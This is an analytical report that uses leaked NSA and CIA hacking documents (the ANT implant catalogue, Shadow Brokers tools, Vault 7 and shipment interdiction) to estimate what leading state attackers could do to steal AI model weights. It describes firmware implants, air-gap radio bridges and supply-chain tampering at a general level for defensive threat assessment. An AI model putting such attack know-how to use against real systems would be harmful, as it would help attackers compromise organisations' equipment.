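# Leaked state hacking tools as evidence of what top attackers could do to AI laboratories

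## The leaks and the question of model weights

Between 2013 and 2017, three leaks exposed hacking tools and internal documents from two American intelligence agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) lost documents first and working software later, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) lost a large store of files from its hacking unit. Together the leaks give the fullest public picture of what a leading state could do to other people's computers between about 2008 and 2016. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) security now use them to estimate what such a state could do to a company that builds the most advanced AI models.

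A thief would most want an AI company's model weights, the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities. Whoever copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), a report on protecting weights from an American policy research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief with the weights avoids the training cost, but still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of its calculations, which he might work out from the weights themselves. The owner cannot take a copy back. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, though no foreign intelligence service is publicly known to have been involved in either.

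There is plenty of evidence that outsiders want what the AI companies have. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI warned in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* that Chinese firms had drawn billions of tokens out of American models to train their own on the answers. This technique, called distillation, produces only an imitation of a model, whereas stolen weights would give the thief the model itself. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that in October the US Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder, concealed in toilet paper, in an executive conference room, and that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who tried to recruit him for an AI venture. No court has convicted him, and a hidden recorder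 is far less sophisticated than the leaked tools.

Whether attackers can steal model weights is a separate question from whether they want to. An opinion column in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, cites detected break-ins at Microsoft, the US State Department and American telecommunications companies as evidence that Chinese hackers have the ability.

### Why the answer rests on leaks

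Detected break-ins make a poor sample because they are the ones attackers eventually failed to hide. RAND interviewed 32 experts, six of them government specialists in information security. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that an estimate based only on detected operations would systematically understate what top attackers can do.

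It also stated that most advanced intrusions persist for years before anyone discovers them. The 2017 study RAND cites for this claim, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, is about the lifespan of undisclosed software flaws and the code that exploits them. A flaw that stays secret for years makes a long, undetected intrusion easier, but the flaw's lifespan is not a measure of how long the intrusion lasts.

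Testimony has the opposite weakness, because officials who know about secret operations cannot show their evidence and outsiders cannot check their claims. Leaks partly avoid both problems, since they come from the attacker's side and include tools that no victim had caught. Even the basic numbers on the scale of state hacking depend on leaks. One of RAND's data points is that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, a figure the Washington Post took from leaked documents.

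The leaks are a biased sample, because all three came from American agencies, while American AI companies worry mostly about foreign ones. Using the NSA's tools as a guide to China's, for example, means assuming that a leading rival can reach roughly the level the NSA had reached some years earlier. That assumption is plausible, but the leaked American files can't be used to test it.

### The three leaks

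The first leak is a body of NSA slides, budgets and internal reports that journalists published from June 2013 onwards. Most came from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. On 29 December 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel added an internal catalogue of spying equipment. *Catalog Advertises NSA Toolbox* (Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker, 2013) presented it as proof that back doors into many everyday devices already existed. Nobody has publicly established whether Snowden supplied the catalogue. It runs to about fifty pages, dated 2008 and 2009, so it was roughly five years old when published. It contained pictures and product descriptions but no working code.

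The second leak did contain working code. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking software that outside analysts traced to the NSA, and it continued until April 2017. Nobody has publicly identified the group. The file dates in the first batch ran up to 2013, so the tools were about three years old when they were released, but they were still dangerous. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, malicious software that locks a computer's files and demands payment, spread using one of the released tools. According to RAND, it hit 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

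The third leak, Vault 7, concerns the CIA. On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks (2017), a website that publishes secret documents, released what it described as 8,761 documents and files from an isolated network inside the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence in Langley, Virginia. Fortune (2017) wrote that the files "allegedly" belonged to the agency. That doubt ended in 2022, when a US jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, of the leak. The files date from 2013 to 2016, according to The Conversation, and include documentation and some code. Vault 7 was the most current of the three leaks when released, with its newest pages about a year old at most.

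| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | NSA staff produce the catalogue sheets |
| 2011 | US spy agencies carry out 231 cyber operations, by the count in leaked documents |
| June 2013 | Newspapers begin to publish Snowden's documents |
| 29 December 2013 | Der Spiegel publishes the NSA catalogue |
| 2013–2016 | CIA staff write the files that later form Vault 7 |
| February 2015 | The Russian security company Kaspersky publishes its own discovery of malware that rewrites hard-drive firmware |
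| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish their first batch of NSA tools |
| 7 March 2017 | WikiLeaks begins the Vault 7 series |
| April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish NSA tools for attacking Windows computers |
| May 2017 | WannaCry spreads around the world |

The public therefore saw these capabilities after a delay of one to five years. As of late 2026, even the newest is about ten years old.

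### The vocabulary of a break-in

Most digital break-ins start from a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware. An exploit is the code or method that uses the flaw to gain access. Once the vendor learns of a vulnerability, it can issue a patch, an update that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability the vendor does not know of, so even a careful customer has no patch to install. RAND expects capable attackers to hold several zero-days at any time.

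After a leak, a flaw usually stops being a zero-day, because the vendor can read the leaked files too. The exploit can still work, since many owners install patches late or never. RAND's examples include the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a software flaw on an employee's home computer for which the software's vendor had released a patch more than two years earlier.

An exploit gets an attacker into the target's equipment once. For lasting secret access, the attacker installs an implant, which can be software, firmware or a physical device. Firmware is low-level code that is stored in a device's own chips and runs beneath the operating system. Attackers favor it because an implant there may survive even if the owner wipes the disk and reinstalls everything.

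Attackers install some implants through interdiction, which means intercepting equipment on its way to a buyer, altering it and sending it on. This matters for the most cautious targets, who keep an air gap, the absence of any network link between a protected system and the outside. An air gap stops an attacker who can only send traffic over the internet, but it does much less against one who can reach the machines before they are delivered.

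Security researchers call each distinct way of getting closer to the thing to be stolen an attack vector. RAND lists 38 for model weights, including bribery, zero-day exploits and armed break-ins. A real operation combines several of them.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND compares attackers by sorting their operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and pairs each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that describes the protection needed to withstand it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2024 work from weights to research secrets and keeps both scales unchanged.

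| Class | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
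| OC4 | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5 |

OC4, the second-highest class, covers standard operations by leading institutions. Such an operation is about as capable as 100 people with experience in a range of fields, including cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations, working for a year with a budget of up to $10 million. They have vast infrastructure and state support, such as legal cover and the interception of communications networks. RAND places many foreign intelligence agencies in this class and estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 such operations a year.

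An OC5 operation has about 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, ten times the people and a hundred times the money of an OC4 operation. The team covers the same range of fields, and its expertise is years ahead of anything public. It has the same help from the state, plus infrastructure and access that the state has built up over decades. Only the few top-priority operations of the most capable states reach this level. The scale rates operations rather than agencies, so one agency can run OC4 operations every week and an OC5 operation once in a long while.

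The budgets cover only the operation itself, not the earlier development of tools. In RAND's example, a buyer might pay $500,000 for a way into the Chrome browser, but a state that has already developed one can reuse it for very little. Leaked toolkits mainly show what tools an agency could draw on before spending anything on a particular target, and they show much less about how many people it would assign to that target.

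RAND defined SL5 more cautiously than SL4. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. In mid-2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet attainable, and it thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out draft requirements for defending against OC5 attackers, which aim to make SL5 attainable by 2028 or 2029.

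How much protection is enough is still disputed. RAND's experts largely agreed about weak attackers but disagreed about strong ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Few people can argue this from direct knowledge, which is why old leaked American files still matter as evidence.

### Three grades of evidence

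A leaked page may show that a tool worked against a real target, or only that someone at an agency described it. This report uses three grades to distinguish such cases.

The lowest grade, "described", applies when a document describes a tool and there is no other trace of it. An example is a program in the NSA catalogue that attacks the firmware of hard drives from Western Digital, Seagate, Maxtor and Samsung, according to the Der Spiegel account that Boing Boing (2013) reproduced. In December 2013 the catalogue was the only public evidence for the program, and whoever wrote it had an interest in making the products sound good.

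A tool or method counts as "used" when a document or physical object shows its use on a target. The Associated Press (2013) relayed a Der Spiegel report, which cited internal NSA documents, that American spies intercepted computer deliveries. This is stronger evidence than a product description because it describes a practice. It is weaker than a record that names the shipment and the customer, and it still comes from the NSA's own files.

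"Confirmed" means that an outsider found the thing independently. In February 2015 Kaspersky published an analysis of malware that its researchers had recovered themselves, including modules that rewrite hard-drive firmware. The company did not name the NSA. Its finding is stronger evidence for the technique in the 2013 catalogue than for the specific product listed there, but it makes the entry hard to dismiss as a boast.

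Each grade applies to a single tool, so one leak can contain tools of all three grades. The grades don't measure how often an agency used a tool, and a low grade is not good evidence that a tool failed. A tool graded "described" may never have been used, or it may have worked well enough that no victim noticed.

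## The NSA's catalogue of hardware and firmware implants

The catalogue that Der Spiegel published in December 2013 lists products that NSA engineers could hide inside other people's equipment. Staff wrote its 49 one-page sheets between June 2008 and April 2009. The engineers worked in a unit called ANT, which Appelbaum and colleagues presumed stood for Advanced or Access Network Technology. The unit supplied Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the NSA's hacking division, when TAO's usual methods weren't enough.

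Most pages of NSA's *ANT Product Data* (2013), the published set of sheets, carry a top-secret marking and a declassification date of January 2032. The agency did not confirm that they were authentic. According to Der Spiegel's companion article, *NSA's Secret Toolbox* (2014), officials called TAO "a unique national asset" and would not discuss specific allegations. The magazine also thought the portions it had seen were very likely far from complete, so ANT probably offered more than the 49 sheets describe.

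Because the catalogue came out in the middle of Snowden's disclosures, many people assumed he had supplied it. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2014), in *NSA Targets the Privacy-Conscious for Surveillance*, suspected a second leaker instead. In *The US Intelligence Community has a Third Leaker*, he grouped the catalogue with two other stories that had reached journalists in Germany, one on the surveillance of Chancellor Angela Merkel and one on the rules of an NSA search system called XKEYSCORE. Snowden had said he was not the source of the Merkel story, and Glenn Greenwald, a journalist who held Snowden's files, had confirmed that the XKEYSCORE rules did not come from them. That is good evidence of a second leaker, but only circumstantial evidence that Snowden did not supply the catalogue. More direct evidence came in 2016 from James Bamford, a writer on American intelligence, who searched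 Snowden's archive and found no reference to the catalogue.

Whether the sheets are genuine matters more for judging the tools than who leaked them. Der Spiegel quoted a separate NSA document from 2004 that describes an implant called VALIDATOR, and several ANT sheets describe tools built to support that implant. This is some evidence that the sheets are genuine. Stronger evidence came in 2016, when JETPLOW, a firewall tool from the catalogue, reappeared among the Shadow Brokers' files.

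### How to read a sheet

A typical sheet has a code name in capitals, a paragraph on what the product does, a diagram, and lines at the foot for status and unit cost. The target system comes first and is usually limited to a few models from one manufacturer, sometimes only with particular software versions. The tools covered certain models on sale in about 2008, a much narrower range than Appelbaum and colleagues suggested when they wrote that "for nearly every lock, ANT seems to have a key in its toolbox". For a model or software version that a tool did not cover, a TAO operator needed another product or further development.

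A tool's installation method shows how close the attacker had to get. Some tools needed only "remote access", which in practice often meant that the operator already controlled the machine over a network. Others needed interdiction, and a few needed "close access". That phrase appears on the sheet for DROPOUTJEEP, an iPhone implant, and Illinois Public Media's *Report Details NSA’s Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data* took it to mean "by hand". ANT hoped to add remote installation to DROPOUTJEEP in a later release.

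A reader who skips the status lines could easily mistake unfinished or unused tools for deployed ones. DROPOUTJEEP was still "in development" in October 2008, so its long list of abilities, from reading text messages to switching on the microphone, described what it was meant to do. Two implants for phone SIM cards were marked "released" but not deployed. ANT staff recorded on at least eleven of the 49 sheets that the tool had been deployed.

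I think the word "deployed" makes it probable that a tool was used, but it proves nothing about any target. The word comes from the unit offering the product, and none of the eleven sheets identifies a victim or a date. Some of the sheets also read like advertising. The one for NIGHTSTAND, a device for attacking Windows computers over Wi-Fi, describes it as "battlefield tested" and gives a range of eight miles under ideal conditions. But the customers were colleagues who could ask around, and ANT staff wrote "not deployed" or "under development" elsewhere, which they had little reason to do if the status line meant nothing. Without further evidence, these tools belong in the grade "described".

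The prices also need careful interpretation. At least thirteen sheets give a unit cost of $0, all for software or firmware, because another copy cost ANT's colleagues nothing once ANT had written the code. The most expensive item, at $250,000, was NEBULA, a portable imitation of a mobile-phone base station.

The table gives these details for the main tools in four families.

| Tool | Equipment it fitted | Way of installation | Status on the sheet | Unit cost |
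|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEITYBOUNCE | Dell PowerEdge 1850, 1950, 2850 and 2950 servers | Remote access or interdiction | Released, deployed | $0 |
| IRONCHEF | HP ProLiant DL380 G5 server | Interdiction | Ready for delivery | $0 |
| JETPLOW | Cisco PIX 500-series and most ASA firewalls | Remote, through an implant already on the firewall | Released, widely deployed | $0 |
| FEEDTROUGH | Six Juniper firewall models | Not given | Deployed on many targets | Not given |
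| HEADWATER | Selected Huawei routers | Remote, over the internet | Ready for deployment | Not given |
| IRATEMONK | PCs with Western Digital, Seagate, Maxtor or Samsung drives | Remote access or interdiction | Released, deployed | $0 |
| COTTONMOUTH-I | PCs with a USB port | Someone attaches the altered plug | Due January 2009 | $20,300, in a batch of 50 |

### Servers

DEITYBOUNCE hid in a server's BIOS, the program on the motherboard that runs before the operating system loads. When the server powered on, DEITYBOUNCE could deliver an installer for whatever spying program the operator had chosen, and the operator could set how often it did so. The spying program could then return after an administrator had wiped the disks. ANT called this ability "persistence", and most of the catalogue's firmware tools exist to provide it.

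DEITYBOUNCE required only modest access by the standards of an intelligence agency. An operator who already controlled the server could install it remotely. If the NSA had intercepted the server in transit, a field officer without technical training could install it from a USB stick. ANT supplied the expertise, so the officer needed only a few minutes alone with the machine.

DEITYBOUNCE supported only Windows 2000, 2003 and XP, and only on listed versions of Dell's BIOS. For servers running Linux, FreeBSD or Solaris, TAO had to order a different tool, SWAP, which combined an altered BIOS with a reserved area of the hard drive.

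IRONCHEF let operators recover if a defender found and removed the implant. It worked with WAGONBED, a small two-way radio circuit that NSA staff added inside the HP server. If the software implant disappeared, they could use the radio link to find out why and reinstall it from a listening post within radio range. The link did not use the target's network, so unplugging the server from the internet would not have cut the operators off.

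That ability took much more effort. NSA staff had to intercept the specific server, open it, fit the device and send it on, and then someone had to run a listening post close enough to pick up the signal. The July 2008 sheet lists IRONCHEF as ready for immediate delivery but not as "deployed", the word used for DEITYBOUNCE.

Hewlett-Packard gave the bluntest response of any manufacturer. A representative told Der Spiegel that the company was not aware of any of the information in the report and did "not believe any of it to be true". But HP was in a poor position to know, because the NSA altered the server after it had left the manufacturer's hands and IRONCHEF's design required no help from the company.

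### Firewalls and routers

A firewall filters the traffic between an organisation's network and the outside, and a router directs traffic from one network to another. An implant on either can monitor the traffic of many computers without being installed on any of them. Nine of the ANT sheets cover firewalls and routers made by Cisco and Juniper in the United States and Huawei in China.

JETPLOW kept another NSA implant, BANANAGLEE, installed on Cisco firewalls by altering the operating system each time the firewall started. If the owner had moved to a version that BANANAGLEE did not support, JETPLOW could install a simpler back door that let operators regain full access later. Upgrading the firewall's software would therefore not necessarily remove the intruder's access.

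Operators could install JETPLOW over the internet only if BANANAGLEE was already on the firewall. JETPLOW made their access persistent but did not help them break in. The same is true of most of ANT's firmware tools in the catalogue, and the exploits TAO used to gain access are mostly absent.

FEEDTROUGH similarly reinstalled BANANAGLEE and a second implant, ZESTYLEAK, on Juniper firewalls. Each time a firewall started, FEEDTROUGH compared its operating system with a list of known versions and reinstalled the implants if it found a match. Otherwise the firewall started normally without them. The customer using FEEDTROUGH had to add each new version to the list. Appelbaum and colleagues wrote that FEEDTROUGH could smuggle NSA programs into mainframe computers, but the sheet mentions only firewalls.

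HEADWATER was a back door for Huawei routers. NSA operators would send it over the internet and install it with an upgrade command. After a restart, they could capture and examine every packet that passed through the router. The sheet does not describe how they gained the access needed to run that command. HEADWATER was part of TURBOPANDA, a joint NSA and CIA effort against Huawei equipment. Judging by its status line, it was ready in June 2008 but had not been deployed, while HALLUXWATER, a related product for Huawei firewalls, already had been.

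The router sheets also show that some of ANT's products were unfinished. Three products whose names end in MONTANA were meant to keep implants on Juniper routers even after the owner replaced the memory card that held the operating system. ANT released the version for the smaller J-series on 30 May 2008, but the versions for the M-series and T-series were still in development and expected by the end of November.

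Cisco told Der Spiegel that it "does not work with any government to modify our equipment" or to build in back doors. Juniper and Huawei said they knew of no such modifications, and Dell said only that it respected and complied with the laws of all countries where it operated. The magazine found nothing in the documents to suggest that the companies had helped or even known. The denials are fairly consistent with the catalogue, because they concern cooperation and the sheets describe tools that NSA staff installed over a network or by diverting a parcel. They do not establish whether the tools worked.

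### Hard drives

IRATEMONK put its code in the hard drive's firmware. It could then substitute its own code for the code that a PC reads from the disk at startup, and so launch an installer for an NSA implant before the operating system loaded.

To install IRATEMONK, a tool for desktops and laptops, the operator needed remote access or interdiction. In either case, an existing NSA implant, UNITEDRAKE or STRAITBIZARRE, uploaded the altered firmware. The sheet lists support for a variety of drives from four manufacturers and for file systems used by Windows, Linux and some versions of Unix. It excludes computers with RAID, which spreads data over several disks and is common in servers. An attacker after data on a large server would have needed another tool, perhaps DEITYBOUNCE, which did support RAID.

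Western Digital told Appelbaum and colleagues that it had no knowledge of such modifications. In this case, outsiders later found the technique in the wild, in the malware that Kaspersky analysed in 2015.

### Disguised plugs with a radio link

The COTTONMOUTH products hid a small computer and a radio inside ordinary connectors. COTTONMOUTH-I fitted inside the plug of a USB cable, and one version came permanently attached to a keyboard. Once plugged in, the device would form a wireless bridge into the target's network. Over the bridge, operators could load exploit software onto the PC, exchange data with an implant there, and reprogram the device in place.

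ANT listed "air-gap bridging" among COTTONMOUTH-I's abilities. A computer with no network connection still has a keyboard and USB ports, and the implant would have given it a radio connection without its owner's knowledge. Somebody had to get the altered plug onto the right machine, and a receiver or relay had to be within range.

The COTTONMOUTH-I sheet, dated 5 August 2008, lists availability as January 2009 and describes nearly everything in the future tense. Appelbaum and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the USB devices "are available in packs of 50", but the sheet is evidence only of a plan to make them available. The other two versions were USB sockets built into the computer. COTTONMOUTH-II, due in September 2008, still needed further integration before it could be deployed, and COTTONMOUTH-III was due in May 2009. A related product, FIREWALK, put a radio in a network socket and existed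 as a prototype in August 2008.

### What the price of a plug shows

ANT quoted $1,015,000 for 50 COTTONMOUTH-I plugs, or $20,300 each. On RAND's scale, one plug would have cost twice the budget of an OC2 operation, the kind a single capable professional hacker could run. All 50 would have slightly exceeded the $1 million ceiling for OC3 and used about a tenth of an OC4 budget.

The catalogue's other prices don't support reading the price of the COTTONMOUTH-I plug as the cost of making it. The plug contained two ANT components that the catalogue also sold separately. TRINITY, a miniature computer, cost $6,250 each in a batch of 100, and HOWLERMONKEY, the radio, cost $750 each in a batch of 40. Together they come to $7,000, about a third of the price of the plug. COTTONMOUTH-II used the same digital hardware as COTTONMOUTH-I but cost only $4,000, less than TRINITY alone. The quotations must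 have included different things, perhaps assembly, design work or the cost of a small production run, but nobody outside the agency knows which.

A custom order of 50 is expensive for reasons that disappear when a manufacturer produces thousands, so any comparison with a later, cheaper device exaggerates the fall in manufacturing cost by an unknown amount.

A device's price can also be a small part of the cost of using it. Four ANT devices cost $30 each. One of them, RAGEMASTER, sat in a monitor cable and had no transmitter of its own. An operator aimed a radar beam at the cable, and the reflected signal carried the picture on the screen. PHOTOANGLO, the radar unit planned for this work, was priced at $40,000, and the operator also needed equipment to rebuild the picture and a place nearby to work from. Der Spiegel reported that the NSA had used a radar system called DROPMIRE to spy on European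 Union representatives in Washington. The catalogue lists DROPMIRE collection among the main uses of an older ANT radar, the CTX4000.

### Rebuilding the gadgets from public parts

Some outsiders tested the catalogue by trying to build the tools in it. According to Motherboard's *Let's Play NSA! The Hackers Open-Sourcing Top Secret Spy Tools*, the leak delighted Michael Ossmann, a radio hardware designer in Colorado. Ossmann (2014) argued in a talk that the open security community could build everything in the catalogue. Dean Pierce, a fellow contributor, came up with the project's name, NSA Playset. Ossmann's abstract for a longer presentation, *The NSA Playset*, makes a slightly more cautious claim, that open-source hardware and software could already provide "nearly all" of the capabilities.

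SecurityWeek's *Hackers Show NSA's Capabilities Are Not Magic* reported that the project had 10 to 20 active contributors, eight of whom had shown tools at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. One of their goals was to publish full technical details so that others could reproduce the devices. By August 2015, about nineteen months after the leak, the collection contained more than a dozen devices, according to HITB, a security conference organiser. The abstract of Black Hat's *The NSA Playset* (2015), a review from that month, mentions tools for USB, mobile-phone networks and Bluetooth, and a family of radar reflectors for eavesdropping. One Playset device, TURNIPSCHOOL, was a USB cable with a concealed short-range radio, similar in purpose to COTTONMOUTH-I.

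A couple of dozen enthusiasts without state backing built working devices with similar functions within two years, which is good evidence that the catalogue's hardware ideas were sound. It is weaker evidence that they could have done the same in 2008, because they had newer parts and already knew from the catalogue what was possible. However, the ANT sheets hint that even then the devices did not depend on exotic components. For two of the $30 devices, NSA staff noted that every part was commercially available and said the advantage was that nobody could trace the parts to the agency.

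According to Help Net Security's *Researchers create inexpensive versions of NSA’s spying tools*, Ossmann thought that replicating the gadgets' functions was not that difficult, but that making them small enough to escape notice might be the bigger problem. The HOWLERMONKEY radio for FIREWALK was a square 16 millimetres across, small enough to fit inside a network socket. A device that does the same job on a visible circuit board is useful for research but fairly useless in a guarded building.

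The Playset also left out much of the catalogue. Ossmann focused on hardware, and none of the project's listed devices rewrites a firewall's start-up code or a hard drive's firmware. Implants that do so require detailed knowledge of one manufacturer's product and must be reworked whenever the manufacturer changes it, as the lists of supported versions for JETPLOW and FEEDTROUGH show. Cheap radios and chips do little to reduce that work.

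## The Snowden documents on intercepted shipments and the scale of NSA hacking

Several sheets in the ANT catalogue list interdiction as a way to install an implant, but they do not explain how the NSA intercepted the shipments. The best account is the NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article that the head of a TAO branch wrote for colleagues in June of that year. (SIGINT, or signals intelligence, is the interception of electronic communications.) Der Spiegel reported in December 2013 that TAO diverted deliveries to secret workshops. The NSA article became public in May 2014, when Greenwald published it in a book with a photograph of NSA staff opening a package. The version that first circulated was cut off before the name of the target. Der Spiegel published a fuller version in January 2015, as Schneier (2015) noted in *Cisco Shipping Equipment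 to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*.

Interdiction is graded "used" because the article describes finished operations and names a victim. Its author was praising his own branch, so he may have overstated how productive the work was.

### From the order to the callback

The procedure began with a shipment of servers, routers or other network equipment on its way to a target. The NSA had to know about the order and roughly when and by what route it would travel. The article does not explain how the agency learned this. Intercepted email is an obvious possible source, but that is an inference.

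The NSA then had the shipment redirected to a secret location. The article says "Intelligence Community partners" provided support but does not say where along the route they acted. *Core Secrets*, an article on the journalist Peter Maass's website, draws on other NSA documents to suggest that clandestine agents in the field may have intercepted and implanted some of the equipment. If so, that equipment did not have to pass through the United States.

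At the secret location, TAO employees opened the package and installed a beacon, a small implant that mainly serves to contact the NSA later and let operators in. A photograph in the article shows a "load station" used to install the beacon. Operators could add other tools once they had a connection, so the beacon itself did not need to do much spying.

The staff repacked the device and sent it on to the customer who had ordered it. The operation could succeed only if he installed it somewhere the beacon could reach the outside world.

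In the article's example, the equipment was going to the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, the state telephone company, for use in its internet backbone, the main lines that carry a country's traffic. The beacon called back after several months. TAO's staff then surveyed the network and discovered that the same backbone carried the company's mobile-phone network, which the NSA had never broken into before. They had not known about this connection when they chose the shipment.

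TAO could then automatically collect the company's call records, which showed who had called whom and where the callers were. It used the same access to reach call records from other mobile networks in the region, and it broke into a telephone switch that gave it the content of selected calls. All of this followed from one altered delivery, though the later steps took further hacking.

The article does not name the manufacturer of the Syrian equipment. One of the photographs shows a Cisco box, and many readers assumed the Syrian equipment was also made by Cisco, but the two may be unrelated.

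### What interdiction needed

An attacker repeating the Syrian operation would have needed to know about the order, control part of the delivery route, and be able to wait months. The attacker would also have needed a working implant for that exact model before the parcel arrived, since a long delay might make the customer suspicious. An air-gapped target would have required one of the ANT catalogue's radio implants instead.

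The NSA preferred remote hacking to interdiction. TAO usually broke into systems remotely to limit risk and cost, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Computer Network Operations*, part of the secret budget request for fiscal year 2013. When that was impossible, TAO turned to field operations, usually with help from other agencies or the military, to place hardware or altered software in or near the target.

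The same request contains the only public cost figure for an operation of this kind. It cuts $3.4 million because a year-long operation to supply Al-Qaeda with altered equipment was ending. The full cost may have been higher, since tools and salaries were probably funded from other budget lines, and the request doesn't show whether the equipment arrived. Still, $3.4 million for a year of work against one high-priority target is well below the $10 million that RAND allows for an OC4 operation.

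No leaked document gives the number of shipments the NSA intercepted.

### Cisco's response

Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama on 15 May 2014, days after the photographs came out. Scuiletti (2014), in *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance*, quotes his objection that customers trusted Cisco to deliver products intact, and his request for new "rules of the road". The following week, Chambers told reporters that countries should promise one another not to interfere with the supply chain, according to Network Computing's *NSA Reports Prompt Chambers To Ask Obama For Changes* (2014).

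In response to the interceptions, Cisco's security chief, John Stewart, said the company would ship equipment for its most sensitive customers under false identities to addresses that had no connection with them, as The Register reported in *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015). If the NSA doesn't know which parcel belongs to the target, it has to intercept many or give up.

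The false name protects the customer only while its link to the real one stays secret. An attacker who had broken into Cisco's order system, or into the customer's email, could still pick out the parcel. Stewart conceded in CIO's *To avoid NSA, Cisco gear gets delivered to strange addresses* that the company loses control once it hands a box to a courier, and that a dedicated team with enough patience becomes more likely to succeed at least once. He also thought the risk was low for most customers, which seems right given how much work each interception took.

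### Supermicro and the Lebanon pagers

An attacker who can alter a product at the factory doesn't need to intercept shipments. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek claimed in "The Big Hack" that Chinese operatives had arranged for factories in China to add tiny chips to server motherboards made for Supermicro, an American company, and that the boards had reached Apple, Amazon and other firms.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. Supermicro later announced that an outside investigator had found no malicious hardware on its boards. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a second article in 2021, which again relied heavily on unnamed sources. Nobody has published an internal document that supports the story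 or produced an altered board for others to examine.

The Supermicro case therefore falls below even the grade "described", which requires a document. The technique is plausible, since the ANT catalogue includes a radio circuit for installation inside an HP server. But the catalogue is evidence only of what the NSA could do to one server in a workshop. A factory attack would spread altered boards across many customers, and each extra board would give someone another chance to find the chip. No altered board has surfaced in eight years, so the story is weak support for any claim about Chinese capabilities.

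In the other later case, the method clearly worked. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded at almost the same time. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded thousands. In November, the office of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, confirmed that he had approved the pager operation.

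Hezbollah's pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, which said that BAC Consulting, a Budapest firm, had made them under licence. The New York Times, citing intelligence officers, reported that BAC was an Israeli front. If so, Hezbollah had ordered from a supplier that Israel controlled, so Israel did not need to discover or intercept the order, and shipping the pagers to a false address would not have protected Hezbollah.

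Setting up a supplier takes longer than diverting a parcel. The attacker has to build a company that passes a buyer's checks, offer a product the buyer wants, and wait for the buyer to choose it. But the attacker then controls the design of the whole batch and can hide changes in parts that a customer has no reason to open. The operation in Lebanon was meant to kill and injure people, but a front company could sell equipment with a hidden transmitter in much the same way.

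### Implants installed and implants used

Interdiction was a small part of the NSA's hacking programme. The agency funded break-ins to individual computers and network devices through a project called GENIE, which TAO ran. GENIE's budget request for 2013 was $651.7 million, up from $615.2 million spent in 2011.

American agencies carried out 231 offensive operations in 2011, nearly three-quarters of them against top-priority targets, SecurityWeek reported, citing the Washington Post. Yet Dark Reading (2013), citing Der Spiegel, reported that TAO alone carried out 279 operations in 2010. The two counts probably use different definitions of an operation. The number of machines the NSA had broken into was several hundred times larger than either count.

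The table shows the growth. The 2004 figure comes from The Intercept (2014), which used Snowden's files. The 2008 and 2011 figures come from the Washington Post, as quoted in Techdirt's *Feds Waged Hundreds Of Cyberattacks On Other Countries*. The staff numbers and the plan for 2013 come from the budget request, and the shares are calculated by division.

| Year | Machines with implants | Machines in full use | Share | GENIE staff posts |
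|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 100–150 | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| 2008 | 21,252 | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| 2011 | 68,975 | 8,448 | 12.2% | 1,566 |
| 2013 (planned) | 85,000–96,000 | 9,000–10,000 | About 10.5% | 1,870 |

The budget calls the two 2013 figures "points of presence" and "active accesses". These appear to be what the Post described as implants and machines in full use, since the Post's projection of at least 85,000 implants matches the bottom of the budget's range.

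In 2011 the NSA made full use of about one in eight of the machines it had implanted. The Post attributed the low share to a shortage of people, because human operators had to take remote control of each machine. It wrote that GENIE had reached this figure "even with a staff of 1,870 people", but that is the number of positions in the 2013 request, 1,231 civilian and 639 military. The number for 2011 was 1,566. Neither total includes contractors, and contract services account for roughly $411 million of the 2013 request, or 63 per cent, so the real workforce was a good deal larger than the Post's sentence suggests.

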